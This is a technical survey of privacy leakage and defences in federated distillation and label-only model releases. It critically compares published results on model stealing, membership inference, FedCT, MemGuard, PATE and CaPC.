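A more important limitation is that equal accuracy does not prove that the server copied anything specific to one client. In the main tests, the clients held the same mix of classes and trained on the same averaged logits, so their models should have been similar. The server already computes that average and could train a model on it without targeting any one client. The two simpler baseline attacks both learn from the victim's own logits, so they do not show how accurate such a model would be. Wan and colleagues also tested clients with uneven mixes of classes, and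 the copy's accuracy still matched the client's (64.02% against 63.99%). But they again measured only accuracy, which does not show whether the copy makes the same mistakes as the client's model.

The experiments were also small. Each client had 1,000 SVHN images or 30 EMNIST images, and most of the networks had two or three layers. The largest had eight layers, and the server copied it as well as the smaller ones.

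### FedLP and what it costs

Wan and colleagues also propose a defence called FedLP, in which each client disturbs its logits before sending them:

1. The client draws one random number, Z, from a bell curve around zero.
2. It tries adding Z to the logits of each class in turn.
3. For each class, it calculates how much this would change the next training step of a copy. It does not know the server's copy, so it uses its own model from the previous round instead.
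4. It picks the class with the largest change, adds Z to that class's logit for every public example, and sends the result.

If the logits are 3, 1 and 0, adding 0.5 to the second changes the confidence scores from 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 to 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039. Wan and colleagues prove that, when the noise is small, putting all of it on one class disturbs the copy's training step at least as much as spreading the same total over every class. The proof covers a single step and gives no limit on the copy's final accuracy.

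In the CIFAR-10 and SVHN setting, the FedLP defence reduced the copy's accuracy from about 71% to about 61%, but it also reduced the accuracy of the client's own model from about 71% to about 59%, so the client gained no advantage over the server. A design in which clients send their scores only once left the client at 63.4% and the copy at 62.5%. In the EMNIST setting, when the copy was held to 70% accuracy, the client lost about 8 points less accuracy with FedLP than with ordinary random noise.

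A server that knows about FedLP might also remove much of the noise. The client adds the same number to the same class for every public example in a round, so the server could look for a class whose average logit has moved suddenly since earlier rounds and shift it back. Averaging several rounds also weakens the noise, because the client draws a new number each round. The reported tests use AdaMSA, which averages but does not look for a shift.

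### What a copied model reveals about a person

Copying a client's model does not by itself reveal information about anyone in the training data. For example, a copy that recognises house numbers as well as the client's model does not show which houses the client photographed. Wan and colleagues argue that an attacker could use the copy to mount other attacks, but they do not test any.

Tests by Shi and colleagues give a rough idea of how much membership information a copied model keeps. When the client refused to score the record in question and the server queried a copy of the client's model instead, the attack found 4.5% of the training records, at a 1% false-positive rate. With the client's own score, it found 20% to 22%, so the copy lost most of the membership information but not all of it. Jagielski and colleagues also found this loss on average, but it varied between records, so a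 few people may be almost as exposed through the copy as through the original.

Other clients are in a weaker position than the server because they normally receive only the average of everyone's scores. Shi and colleagues believe that little membership information survives the averaging, but they cite two earlier attacks by clients that judged membership correctly 67% and up to 75% of the time on CIFAR-100, compared with 50% for random guessing.

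## Experiments that compare full scores with labels alone

The data-processing inequality guarantees that a label reveals no more than the scores it comes from, but it does not give the size of the difference. Experiments can measure this difference by giving one observer the scores for a set of inputs and another only the labels for the same inputs.

### Recovering labels that a model memorised

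Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, compared full scores with labels alone on data that had no patterns. They placed random points on a plane and gave each one a random label from 20 classes, so one point's label gave no information about another's. They trained a neural network, the teacher, until it labelled every point correctly, which it could only do by memorising them. Then they trained student networks of the same design on 60% of the points and tested them on the other 40%.

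Students trained on the class labels classified about 6% of the held-out points correctly, compared with 5% for guessing. Students trained on the teacher's soft labels, at a temperature of 20, classified about 66% correctly. Both groups trained on the same points, and the teacher made no mistakes, so their training data differed only in the scores.

Training fits one set of weights to all the teacher's points at once, so the teacher's scores at any point also depend on points the student never sees. Each soft label gives the student 19 independent numbers about the teacher, because the 20 scores add up to 1. With enough of these numbers, only one function fits them all, and a student that finds it gives the same answers as the teacher everywhere, including at the held-out points.

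For a linear model with two classes, the required amount of data follows from counting equations. The teacher has one weight per input feature, 1,600 in these tests, and each logit gives one linear equation in the weights. The calculation is the same as in the equality solving attack, except that the unknowns are the weights. A linear model of this size can memorise random labels for up to about 3,200 points. If it memorises 2,400 and the student receives the logits for 80% of them, the student has 1,920 equations for 1,600 unknowns, so it can calculate the weights and label the other 480 points correctly. Accuracy on held-out points reached 99% when the teacher had memorised about 1.26 points per weight, close to the 1.25 predicted by counting equations.

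The effect also appeared in a small language model. Behrens and Zdeborová trained GPT-2 to memorise a random class, out of 1,000, for each of 6,000 sequences of random numbers. Students that received soft labels for 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences classified 21%, 52% and 65% of the remaining sequences correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

Behrens and Zdeborová also tested which scores matter. With 100 classes, they removed every example of one class from the student's data but left that class's scores in the other soft labels, and the student still recognised the missing class well. In another test, they replaced the smallest scores in each soft label with zero. Zeroing one score out of 100 made the student much worse in cases where it would otherwise have copied the teacher, and they suggest that releasing only the top-k scores may therefore not pass on memorised information. The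 test does not establish this privacy benefit, because zeroing the smallest score removes no information. The scores add up to 1, so the smallest can be worked out from the other 99. The student did worse because it was learning to match a false zero, and an observer could avoid this by treating the score as missing.

The 6% result for labels applies only to an observer with a fixed set of inputs. Those labels were useless to the student because they were random and existed before the teacher did. An observer who chooses the inputs could learn much more, because the teacher's labels for other inputs depend on what it memorised. Asking the teacher to label a held-out point would give them the right answer immediately.

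### Sharing labels in federated distillation

Abourayya, Kleesiek and colleagues (2023), in *Little is Enough*, propose a version of federated distillation called FedCT, for federated co-training, in which clients share only labels:

1. Each client trains its model on its private data and on the public examples, using the current labels for the public ones.
2. At regular intervals, it sends the server its predicted label for every public example.
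3. The server takes the majority label for each example and sends the result back.
4. The clients replace their old public labels with the new ones and continue training.

Clients do not need neural networks for this, so some could use decision trees while others use random forests.

The researchers compared FedCT with distributed distillation, in which clients share soft labels, and federated averaging, in which they share model weights. They used five clients with similar mixes of data. To measure leakage, they ran membership inference attacks and calculated the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that an attack gives a random training record a higher suspicion score than a random record from outside the training data. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. The table shows test accuracy, with the attack's AUC in brackets.

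| Dataset | Labels (FedCT) | Soft labels | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 77% (0.52) | 70% (0.61) | 77% (0.73) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 84% (0.51) | 82% (0.60) | 83% (0.72) |
| Pneumonia (chest X-rays) | 78% (0.51) | 78% (0.63) | 74% (0.76) |
| MRI (brain scans) | 64% (0.52) | 68% (0.60) | 66% (0.73) |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 91% (0.53) | 73% (0.59) | 91% (0.71) |

Sharing only labels leaked the least on every dataset and lowered accuracy only on the MRI data, by four percentage points. That loss means little, because it amounts to about two of the 53 scans in the test set.

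The attacks on weights are not directly comparable with the others. Abourayya and colleagues ran 500 attack rounds against shared weights but only one against labels and soft labels, because an observer can study a copy of the weights for as long as it likes.

The near-perfect figures for labels also need care. In these tests, the server may send clients a forged public dataset that contains the records it suspects. Even one label per record can then reveal membership, because models are usually more accurate on their training data. The simplest attack assumes that a record was in the training data if the model labels it correctly. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, call this the gap attack. With equal numbers of training records and other records, both its accuracy and its AUC are

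1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2

If FedCT's clients had fitted their private CIFAR-10 images perfectly, the gap attack would have an AUC of about 0.62, well above the reported 0.52. For the MRI scans, the gap attack's AUC would be 0.68. Abourayya and colleagues give test accuracy but not training accuracy for these comparisons. Either the clients reached only about 81% accuracy on their own CIFAR-10 images, or the reported attack failed to use information that a single label contains.

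Another comparison suggests that leakage depends on how models train as well as on what they release. In PATE, an earlier design, separate teacher models vote on labels for a student model, and PATE releases only the winning labels. An observer of PATE sees less than FedCT's server, which receives every client's labels, but the attack's AUC was higher against PATE, at 0.58 to 0.60. Abourayya and colleagues think PATE's teachers may overfit because they train to completion before they vote.

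### When clients hold very different data

FedCT depends on most clients being right about the public examples. If each client has seen only a few classes, most clients have never seen the correct class for a given example, so the majority label is often wrong. Abourayya and colleagues tested this with ten clients and also tried a stricter rule that uses an example only if 90% of clients agree on its label.

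| Mix of classes | Majority label | 90% agreement | Soft labels | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately uneven | 79.75% | 79.68% | 76.84% | 81.50% |
| Half the data very uneven | 79.05% | 78.08% | 72.19% | 79.50% |
| All the data very uneven | 62.52% | 73.58% | 55.80% | 73.46% |

On the most uneven data, majority voting was 11 points behind weight sharing, and the stricter rule closed the gap. This rule discards most of the public examples at first, but the rest have reliable labels, and after several exchanges the clients agree on almost all the public examples. Soft labels did even worse than majority voting, so withholding the scores is not why majority voting fell behind.

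Accuracy also depends on the public data. With CIFAR-10 as the private data, FedCT reached 77% when the public images also came from CIFAR-10 and 65% when they came from CIFAR-100, which shares no classes with CIFAR-10. In a separate test, clients that trained alone reached 73%. Sharing labels on a poorly matched public dataset may therefore give lower accuracy than training alone.

### Adding noise to the labels

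Abourayya and colleagues also built a differentially private version, DP-FedCT. Each client writes its labels as a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each public example and a column for each class, and randomly flips some of the entries before sending it. At a stated ε of 0.1, accuracy was 1 to 5 points lower than FedCT's, and the attack's AUC stayed between 0.51 and 0.53.

The amount of noise depends on how many entries one training record could change. The researchers estimated this by comparing the labels from one dataset with those from 100 datasets that each differed from it by one record. On Fashion-MNIST, the largest change was about 3,000 entries. A sample of 100 can miss a larger change, in which case the guarantee would be weaker than stated. They calculate that the worst case, in which all 50,000 public labels change, would raise ε from 0.1 to about 1.7. Under their own definition,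 ε would be twice that, because changing a label changes two entries in the table, one from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1.

A bigger problem is that the reported accuracy seems too high for the amount of noise that ε = 0.1 requires. Suppose each entry is flipped independently with probability p. Changing one entry then changes the probability of the released table by a factor of up to (1 − p)/p. To keep the combined factor for 3,000 entries within e^0.1, p must be about 0.49999, which makes the released table almost random. Even if a record could change only one public label, p would have to be 0.4875. A vote among five clients could not average out that much noise. Yet on SVHN, clients using DP-FedCT reached 86% accuracy, ten points more than clients that trained alone. The tests probably used much less noise than the stated ε requires.

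The proof also covers a single exchange of labels, while the clients in the Fashion-MNIST test exchanged labels 400 times.

### L-Attack and LabelAvg

A server that can plant examples in the public dataset can do more than test for membership. Xiao, Yang and colleagues, in *Privacy Leakage from Logits Attack and Its Defense in Federated Distillation*, published an attack in 2024 that uses a client's logits to draw images resembling its private data. They call it L-Attack. The server trains an image generator with the client's own model as the judge:

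1. The server generates an image and adds it to the public dataset, along with several copies that it has altered slightly in random directions.
2. The client sends back logits for all of them, as it does for any public example.
3. The server checks which alterations made the client's model more confident that the image belongs to the target class.
4. It uses this to estimate how to improve the generator, and repeats the process.

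During attack rounds, the server also returns the client's own logits instead of the average, so that training continues as usual. Xiao and colleagues call the server semi-honest, although it breaks the protocol by planting images and replacing the average.

The researchers tested the attack on handwritten digits, clothing and faces. Each client held two classes, and in the digit and clothing tests the public dataset left out the classes of the client under attack. They used an image-recognition network to score how similar the generated images were to real ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. The generated images scored 0.92 to 0.96, while random noise scored between −0.62 and −0.33. Random noise is a weak baseline. A generated 7 might also score well against a real 1, because both are thin white strokes on black, and the researchers did not compare the generated images with images of the wrong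 class. They also continued training until the images were good enough, which a real server could not judge without seeing the private data.

In their defence, LabelAvg, each client sends its top K labels and a weight for each, though the method is often described simply as sharing labels. The weight is the label's logit divided by the largest logit. For logits of 3, 1 and 0 and K = 2, the client would send "approve" with a weight of 1 and "refer" with a weight of 0.33. The server combines the clients' labels and weights into a soft label and returns it to them.

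LabelAvg was 0.3 to 1.5 points more accurate than FedMD in four tests where all clients used the same type of model. The researchers chose the K that gave the best result on each dataset. With K = 2 or 3, LabelAvg would have been less accurate than FedMD on handwriting data.

L-Attack failed to produce recognisable images against LabelAvg, but Xiao and colleagues gave the attacker only the combined soft label. The server receives each client's labels and weights separately, and slightly altering an image would still change the weights. A server that used them directly might do better.

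The weights can also leak features in the same way as scores. Suppose the bank from the earlier example, which knows the model's parameters, received LabelAvg's output for all three classes. If "refer" has a weight of 0.651, its logit is 0.651 times the "approve" logit. Both logits are weighted sums of the applicant's deposits and purchases, so this gives a linear equation in those two features. The "decline" weight gives a second equation, and the bank can solve for both features. LabelAvg is not designed for that setting, but the example shows that its output is closer to a list of scores than to a label.

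### Defences that change the scores but not the label

Many defences keep the scores but make them less informative. Shokri and colleagues proposed three ways to do this in the 2017 version of *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*:

- Release only the top-k scores.
- Round the scores.
- Raise the softmax temperature.

None of them normally changes which class ranks highest.

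MemGuard, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2019, is a more targeted defence. It alters each confidence vector so that an attack model can no longer distinguish training records from others, but it never changes the predicted label. For example, it might change the bank's scores from 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 to 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, so that a memorised record looks like one the model classifies with low confidence.

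Defences that change the scores but keep the labels, which Choquette-Choo and colleagues call confidence masking, cannot stop an attack that uses only labels. The researchers implemented the strongest possible version of MemGuard, which can change the scores in any way that keeps the label, and attacked models trained on four tables of personal data. Half of the records they tested came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

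| Dataset | Gap attack (one label) | Attack on scores | Attack on scores with MemGuard | Label-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census data) | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Purchase (shopping) | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Location (places visited) | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |

MemGuard reduced the attack on scores to guessing, at 50.0% accuracy, but had no effect on the label-only attack, which was within four points of the attack on unprotected scores. The 50.0% should have been a warning sign, because anyone who receives the scores also knows the label and can always do at least as well as the gap attack. The attack on scores did worse because it had learned what training records look like without MemGuard. Choquette-Choo and colleagues recommend using the gap attack as a check. If an attack on scores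 does much worse than the gap attack, the defence is probably just hiding the signal from the attack on scores.

On the Adult data, the label-only attack did no better than the gap attack, and the attack on scores did only slightly better, because the model had not overfitted much.

### Measuring confidence with labels alone

Label-only attacks rely on the fact that a model's confidence in an answer is related to how much the input has to change before the answer changes. For a logistic regression with two classes, the relationship is exact. If the model gives an input a score of v, the distance from that input to the point where the label flips is

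ln(v / (1 − v)) / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. If that length is 2, an input with a score of 0.9 is 1.10 from the boundary, while an input with a score of 0.6 is only 0.20 from it. An observer who knows the weights and can find the nearest point where the label flips can calculate the score. The bank used the same idea earlier when it submitted false incomes to find the point where "approve" became "refer".

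In neural networks the relationship is only approximate, but training records still tend to be further from the boundary. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (Li and Zhang, 2020) measured this on a model trained on CIFAR-10. Changing the model's label required altering training images by an average of 1.08 and other images by an average of 0.11.

There are several ways to estimate the distance:

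- Boundary attacks start from an input that the model puts in a different class and move it towards the suspected record, staying on the other side of the boundary. The remaining distance shows how secure the original label was.
- Noise attacks add random changes to many copies of the record and count how many keep the same label. The label-only results in the table above come from this method, with 10,000 queries per record.
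- Augmentation attacks shift or rotate an image by a few pixels or degrees, and need fewer than ten queries.

The Purchase result, where the label-only attack did better than the attack on scores, is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the attack on scores used one confidence vector, while the label-only attack used labels for 10,000 different inputs. An attacker with scores for all 10,000 inputs could do at least as well as the label-only attack.

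Augmentation attacks also show that a more accurate model can leak more. Developers often train image models on shifted copies of each image to reduce overfitting. In one test by Choquette-Choo and colleagues, this raised accuracy on new images from 49.7% to 58.7%. It weakened the boundary attack and the attack on scores, but it strengthened the augmentation attack because the model had also learned to recognise the shifted copies of its training images.

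Of the defences tested, only differentially private training and a strong penalty on large weights consistently reduced the leak, and both substantially lowered accuracy. Private training worked best when the model had first been trained on public data.

### How many queries an attack needs

Most label-only attacks need many queries. On CIFAR-10, the boundary attack of Choquette-Choo and colleagues matched the attack on scores with about 2,500 queries per record, which would cost around $0.25 on a commercial service. Below 300 queries, the noise attack worked best. Even with fewer than 100 queries, their attacks were four points better than the gap attack.

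Li and Zhang used up to 15,000 queries and found that results levelled off after 2,500. They also report an AUC of 0.82 on CIFAR-10 after 131 queries, and conclude that limiting queries is unlikely to be a good defence. However, the gap attack had an AUC of 0.815 on the same model with a single query, so using 131 queries was barely better. The model was also heavily overfitted, since a gap attack AUC of 0.815 implies that it was 63 percentage points more accurate on its training images than on new ones.

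These attacks work only if the observer can choose the inputs, which depends on the type of collaboration:

- In federated distillation, a server that chooses the public dataset can add altered copies of a suspected record. FedCT's CIFAR-10 test used 10,000 public images per exchange, which is enough to send 300 noisy copies of 33 records. Clients could notice so many near-identical images and refuse to label them.
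- If the clients fix the public dataset in advance, the server cannot test a record in this way. The label-only attacks above then do not apply directly, which is why Abourayya and colleagues distinguish FedCT from systems that release labels for private records.
- In vertical federated learning, the bank can change only its own features. It cannot add noise to an applicant's deposits, because the fintech company supplies them.

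Fixing the inputs does not entirely remove the risk. Li and Zhang also describe a transfer attack that never queries the target model on the suspected record. The attacker collects the model's labels for a separate dataset of similar records, trains its own model on them, and checks how well this copy predicts the suspected record. The attack had an AUC of 0.94 on the overfitted CIFAR-10 model. It needs public data similar to the private data, and it worked less well with smaller datasets. FedCT's server receives the same kind of information, because it sees each client's labels for thousands of public examples, but Abourayya and colleagues did not test FedCT against this attack.

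### What an average hides

Most of these experiments report an average over all records, as accuracy or AUC. An average close to guessing can still leave a few people completely exposed. Suppose that a client's training data contains 1,000 patients, and an attack identifies 40 of them with certainty but learns nothing about the other 960. Its AUC would be

0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.52

This figure, reported for FedCT on CIFAR-10, is equally consistent with a tiny leak spread over everyone, which would matter much less.

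Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr make this criticism in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*. Abourayya and colleagues cite that paper when warning that their own measure may be inaccurate for the most vulnerable records. A better measure is the share of training records that an attack identifies while wrongly flagging very few records from outside the training data. Shi and colleagues use this measure in their tests of federated distillation. No such figures exist for FedCT, so its advantage over soft labels is known only on average.

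The same criticism applies to the evidence that labels can leak about as much as scores. Choquette-Choo and colleagues report mostly average accuracy, and Li and Zhang report AUC, so an attacker who wants to be sure about one person may still do much better with scores. According to *OSLO* (2024), earlier label-only attacks identified few training records at a low false-positive rate, possibly in part because they measured distances badly. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) found that a standard boundary attack missed the shortest distance for more than half of the records. An improved version, which tries every other class and compares each record with its neighbours, made its largest gains at low false-positive rates. The disadvantage of having only labels may therefore shrink as attacks improve.

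In another test, Choquette-Choo and colleagues attacked only unusual records, those with few similar neighbours in the data. This always made their attacks more precise, and the label-only boundary attack did as well as the attack that used scores. Someone with a rare combination of symptoms could therefore face a higher risk than average, even if the model releases only labels.

### A result that differential privacy should rule out

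The FedCT experiments also include a version of federated averaging that adds noise to the shared weights, with a stated ε of 0.1. The attack's AUC against this version was between 0.62 and 0.71. AUCs that high should be impossible if the guarantee covers each training record.

At ε = 0.1, one record can make any result at most 1.105 times as likely, so an attack that wrongly flags 10% of outside records can correctly flag at most about 11% of training records. The same limit applies in reverse to the records that the attack does not flag. Taken together, these limits give a maximum AUC of

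e^ε / (1 + e^ε) = 1.105 / 2.105 = 0.525

A small δ barely changes this. An AUC of 0.62 requires an ε of at least 0.49, and an AUC of 0.71 at least 0.90.

The most likely explanation is that 0.1 is the privacy loss of a single exchange. On Fashion-MNIST, the clients exchanged weights 400 times. Adding up the losses gives a total ε of 40, which allows an AUC of almost 1. More careful accounting would give a smaller total, but Abourayya and colleagues state neither δ nor how they added up the losses. Alternatively, an error in the code may have made the noise too weak. The training records may also have differed systematically from the records they were compared with, which would let an attack tell the two groups apart without learning anything from the model.

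The noise reduced accuracy by 9 to 20 points but lowered the attack's AUC by only 0.01 to 0.11. Until someone explains this result, the comparison cannot show that sharing labels protects clients better than properly calibrated differential privacy does.

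## Proofs of privacy for releasing only a noisy label

An experiment measures only the attacks that were tried, and a better attack may do more. A proof of differential privacy limits every attack, including ones nobody has thought of yet, whatever the attacker's computing power or background knowledge. At ε = 2, for example, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of outside records can correctly flag at most e² × 1%, or about 7.4%, of training records. The attacks that Shi and colleagues ran on shared scores, without such a guarantee, found up to 35.8%.

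The limit holds only if the system meets the proof's assumptions by drawing the noise as specified, keeping it secret and counting every release. DP-FedCT's accuracy, for instance, was higher than the noise required by its stated ε would allow. The proof must also limit what an attacker can learn, and PRIVEE's proof that infinitely many confidence vectors fit a release does not.

### Voting with noise

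The best-known proofs for releasing only a label come from PATE, short for private aggregation of teacher ensembles. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, set it out as follows:

1. The data owner splits the private data into parts that do not overlap and trains a separate model, called a teacher, on each part.
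2. Each teacher votes for one class on a public, unlabelled example.
3. An aggregator counts the votes and adds random noise to each class's count.
4. It releases only the class with the highest noisy count.
5. A student model trains on the public examples with these labels.

Only the student model is released. Once it has its labels, it can make any number of predictions without further privacy loss, because processing the output of a differentially private mechanism cannot weaken the guarantee.

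Voting works well for this purpose because it limits each record's influence. Each record is in only one teacher's training data, so even if it changes that teacher's model completely, it can only move one vote from one class to another.

Suppose 100 hospitals each train a model and vote on whether an X-ray shows pneumonia. The system needs noise because the privacy guarantee has to hold for every possible set of votes. If the vote is 90 to 10, or even 55 to 45, one hospital switching doesn't change the winner. But Dziedzic, Choquette-Choo and colleagues point out in *Beyond federation* that when the votes are evenly split, one party can decide the label, perhaps because its model has overfitted to a single new record.

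The 2016 version of PATE uses Laplace noise, which has a sharp peak at zero and a scale of 1/γ. With two classes and a gap of g votes, the chance that the noise puts the losing class ahead is

(2 + γg) / (4e^(γg))

The main experiments used γ = 0.05, a scale of 20 votes. The table applies the same noise to the hospitals.

| Votes (pneumonia–healthy) | Chance of releasing "healthy" | Chance after one hospital switches to "healthy" |
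|---|---|---|
| 90–10 | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| 55–45 | 37.9% | 40.2% |

One hospital's switch multiplies the chance of "healthy" by about 1.09 in the first row and 1.06 in the second. Both are below the proof's limit of e^0.1, or about 1.105. Papernot and colleagues use a known theorem to bound the privacy loss from each label at ε = 2γ, which is 0.1 here.

The table also shows that when the hospitals are split 55 to 45, the noise makes the released label differ from the majority's choice 38% of the time.

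### What withholding the counts gains

Releasing only the winning label can give a much better privacy guarantee than releasing all the noisy counts, depending on how the designer calculates ε.

A privacy bound that ignores the actual votes is the same for releasing only the winning label as for releasing all the noisy counts. Switching one vote changes two counts by 1 each. With Laplace noise of scale 1/γ, each change adds γ to the bound, so the bound for all the noisy counts is 2γ, the same as for the winner alone. This also holds for Gaussian noise. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) replaced the Laplace noise with Gaussian noise and derived the bound for the winner from the bound for the noisy counts. The winner depends only on those counts, so it can't reveal more than they do.

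The gain comes from bounds that depend on the votes. The privacy loss of an outcome is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the original votes to its probability after the switch. The table shows how large this loss is on average, with the same noise as before.

| Votes | Average loss, all noisy counts | Average loss, winner only |
|---|---|---|
| 90–10 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
| 55–45 | 0.0025 | 0.0011 |

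Releasing the noisy counts causes the same average privacy loss however the hospitals vote, because the noise hides a change from 90 to 89 votes no better than a change from 55 to 54. Releasing only the winning label causes about half that loss when the hospitals are divided, and about 1/24 of it when they mostly agree. With a 90–10 vote, the observer nearly always sees "pneumonia", whether or not one hospital changes its vote. The rare answer "healthy" still reveals almost as much as the worst-case bound allows, so the bound for a single label does not improve. Over hundreds of labels, however, the total privacy loss depends mostly on the average loss per label.

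In practice, the calculated ε is much lower when the calculation uses the teachers' votes. In the 2016 experiments, 100 labels for MNIST had a total ε of 5.80 without the votes and 2.04 with them. For 1,000 labels on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, the totals were about 26 and 8.19. In 2018, Papernot and colleagues used the votes of 5,000 teachers to train a student to recognise 150 printed symbols. Standard accounting gave an ε of 10.14, and accounting based on the votes gave 0.84. *Quantifying Membership Privacy via Information Leakage* (2020) also proves, with a different measure of leakage, that stronger agreement among teachers reduces leakage.

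Grivet Sébert, Pinot and colleagues (2020) considered sending the student the whole noisy histogram of votes in *SPEED*, a voting system that uses encryption. They decided against it because this "would provide much worse DP guarantees". That is true for their total privacy bounds, which depend on the votes, but not for the basic bound for one label, which they also give as 2γ. A system that reports only an ε computed without using the votes could release its noisy counts without changing that ε.

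With Gaussian noise, releasing only the label with the highest noisy count can give a stronger guarantee than releasing all the noisy counts. *On the Privacy of Selection Mechanisms with Gaussian Noise* (Lebensold, Precup and Balle, 2024) shows that if the counts have a known maximum, releasing only this label satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0. Releasing the noisy counts never does, because extreme noise values make the ratio of an output's probabilities on neighbouring datasets arbitrarily large. The improvement helps most when ε is small and there is little data.

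When privacy accounting is based on the votes, ε depends on private data, so publishing it can leak information. Papernot and colleagues say that the exact value should not be revealed, although their own results report it. They estimate that releasing it safely would require noise with a scale below 0.5 for MNIST and 1.0 for SVHN. According to the 2018 paper, the resulting increase in ε is less than half of the original estimate.

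### Reconciling the papers' conventions

The papers describe the effect of one changed vote differently, which can make their ε values look inconsistent. Moving a vote changes two counts by 1 each, so the total change is 2 and the straight-line distance between the old and new counts is √2. Choquette-Choo and colleagues say that CaPC adds noise for "a sensitivity of 1", which is the change in a single count.

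With Laplace noise, the privacy loss depends on the total change in the vote counts, so a scale of 20 gives ε = 2/20 = 0.1 per label. The 2016 PATE paper states 0.05 when describing its experiments, but its theorem gives 0.1 and its totals follow the theorem. With Gaussian noise, the privacy loss depends on the Euclidean distance between the vote counts, which the 2018 analysis includes. CaPC uses that analysis to calculate ε, so its totals should be right.

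The papers also define neighbouring datasets differently. In PATE they differ in one training record, while in SPEED they differ in one whole teacher. The privacy bounds are the same because PATE's proof assumes that one record could change its teacher's vote on every example. If each hospital trains one teacher, the guarantee therefore covers all of that hospital's data, which a record-level guarantee normally does not.

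### Refusing to answer

Privacy loss is greatest and labels are least reliable when the teachers' votes are divided. The 2018 version of PATE therefore adds noise to the highest vote count and gives the student a label only if the result reaches a threshold, usually 60% to 80% of the number of teachers.

With 100 hospitals, a threshold of 70 and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 15, a vote of 90 to 10 would pass about 91% of the time and a vote of 55 to 45 about 16% of the time. The check uses some of the privacy budget even when no label is released. In one set of experiments, it used between a third and a half of the total.

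The results were still better overall than the original method's. On SVHN, the student reached 91.6% accuracy with 3,098 labels at ε = 4.96, while the original method reached 90.7% with 1,000 labels at ε = 8.19. A model trained directly on the private data reached 92.8%.

### How CaPC hides the votes

PATE's aggregator sees every vote, which is fine if one organisation owns all the teachers. Hospitals that don't trust each other need another arrangement. In CaPC, one hospital asks and the others answer. Suppose the possible classes are pneumonia, bronchitis and healthy:

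1. The asking hospital encrypts the X-ray with its own key and sends it to every answering hospital.
2. Each answering hospital runs its model on the encrypted X-ray and obtains encrypted logits, which it cannot read. Say they are 3, 1 and 0.
3. It subtracts a random number from each logit, still under encryption, and sends back the result. If the random numbers are 17, −42 and 8, the asking hospital decrypts −14, 43 and −8, which tell it nothing about the logits.
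4. The two hospitals run a garbled circuit, a protocol that lets two parties compute a result without showing each other their inputs. It removes the random numbers, finds the highest logit and writes the vote as (1, 0, 0). Each hospital receives only a random-looking share of the vote, for example (58, −23, 91) and (−57, 23, −91), which add up to it.
5. Each answering hospital sends its share to a separate party called the privacy guardian. The guardian adds up the shares and adds noise, while the asking hospital adds up the shares it holds.
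6. The guardian and the asking hospital run another garbled circuit. It combines their two totals and tells the asking hospital which class has the highest noisy count. The guardian learns nothing.

The random numbers in step 3 are essential because the asking hospital holds the decryption key. Without them, it would receive every other hospital's logits, the most detailed output. Choquette-Choo and colleagues prove that the protocol reveals only the final label, provided that everyone follows it and the guardian colludes with nobody.

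### What CaPC achieved in tests

The main experiments divided SVHN among 250 parties and CIFAR-10 among 50. In both tests, three parties requested about 550 labels each and then retrained their models with those labels.

| Dataset | Parties | Standard deviation of the noise | ε | Average gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 250 | 40 | 2 | 1.92 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 7 | 20 | 4.09 points |

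The factor e^ε is about 7.4 for SVHN and about 485 million for CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 guarantee provides almost no formal protection.

The calculation of the total shows where these values come from. If the accounting ignores the votes, T labels with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ cost

ε = Tλ/σ² + ln(1/δ) / (λ − 1)

where the designer may choose any λ above 1 and picks the one that gives the smallest total. For 550 labels and δ = 10⁻⁶, this gives about 4.7 on SVHN and 36 on CIFAR-10. Agreement among the parties roughly halved both figures. Without it, even the noisier SVHN setting would have had a fairly weak guarantee.

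More parties gave better results on both measures in a separate SVHN test.

| Parties | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy (points) | 0.62 | 1.45 | 2.39 | 3.07 | 3.87 |
| ε | 3.50 | 3.32 | 2.60 | 2.40 | 1.91 |

Part of this gain came about because the total amount of data was fixed, so each of the 400 parties had less data, started with a worse model and had more room to improve.

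CaPC helped when the parties used different model designs, with an average gain of 2.64 points on SVHN. It helped more when some classes were rare, which the experimenters tested by removing 80% of the examples of three CIFAR-10 classes and 90% of those of two SVHN classes. Accuracy averaged over classes, with each class counting equally, rose by up to 9.94 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.67 on SVHN. The best results came when a party asked about the inputs its own model was least certain of.

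Encryption makes each answer slow. For a small test network, one encrypted prediction took 14 seconds at the lowest security setting listed and 29 seconds at the next. Sharing the vote added 0.12 seconds per answering party, and the final step with the guardian took 0.03 seconds. At 14 seconds each, 550 queries would occupy an answering hospital's computer for a little over two hours, and longer with a larger model. That seems acceptable for building a training set but is slow for an emergency department.

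### Three other designs

SPEED, PRICURE and CaPriDe solve similar problems, but they release different things to different parties.

| System | What it releases | Who adds noise | Main trust assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaPC | The noisy winner, to the asking party | The privacy guardian | The guardian colludes with nobody |
| SPEED | The noisy winner, to the student | All teachers together | The student and the server do not collude |
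| PRICURE | The noisy winner, to the client, and every model's full output, to the aggregator | The aggregator | The aggregator is honest and two servers do not collude |
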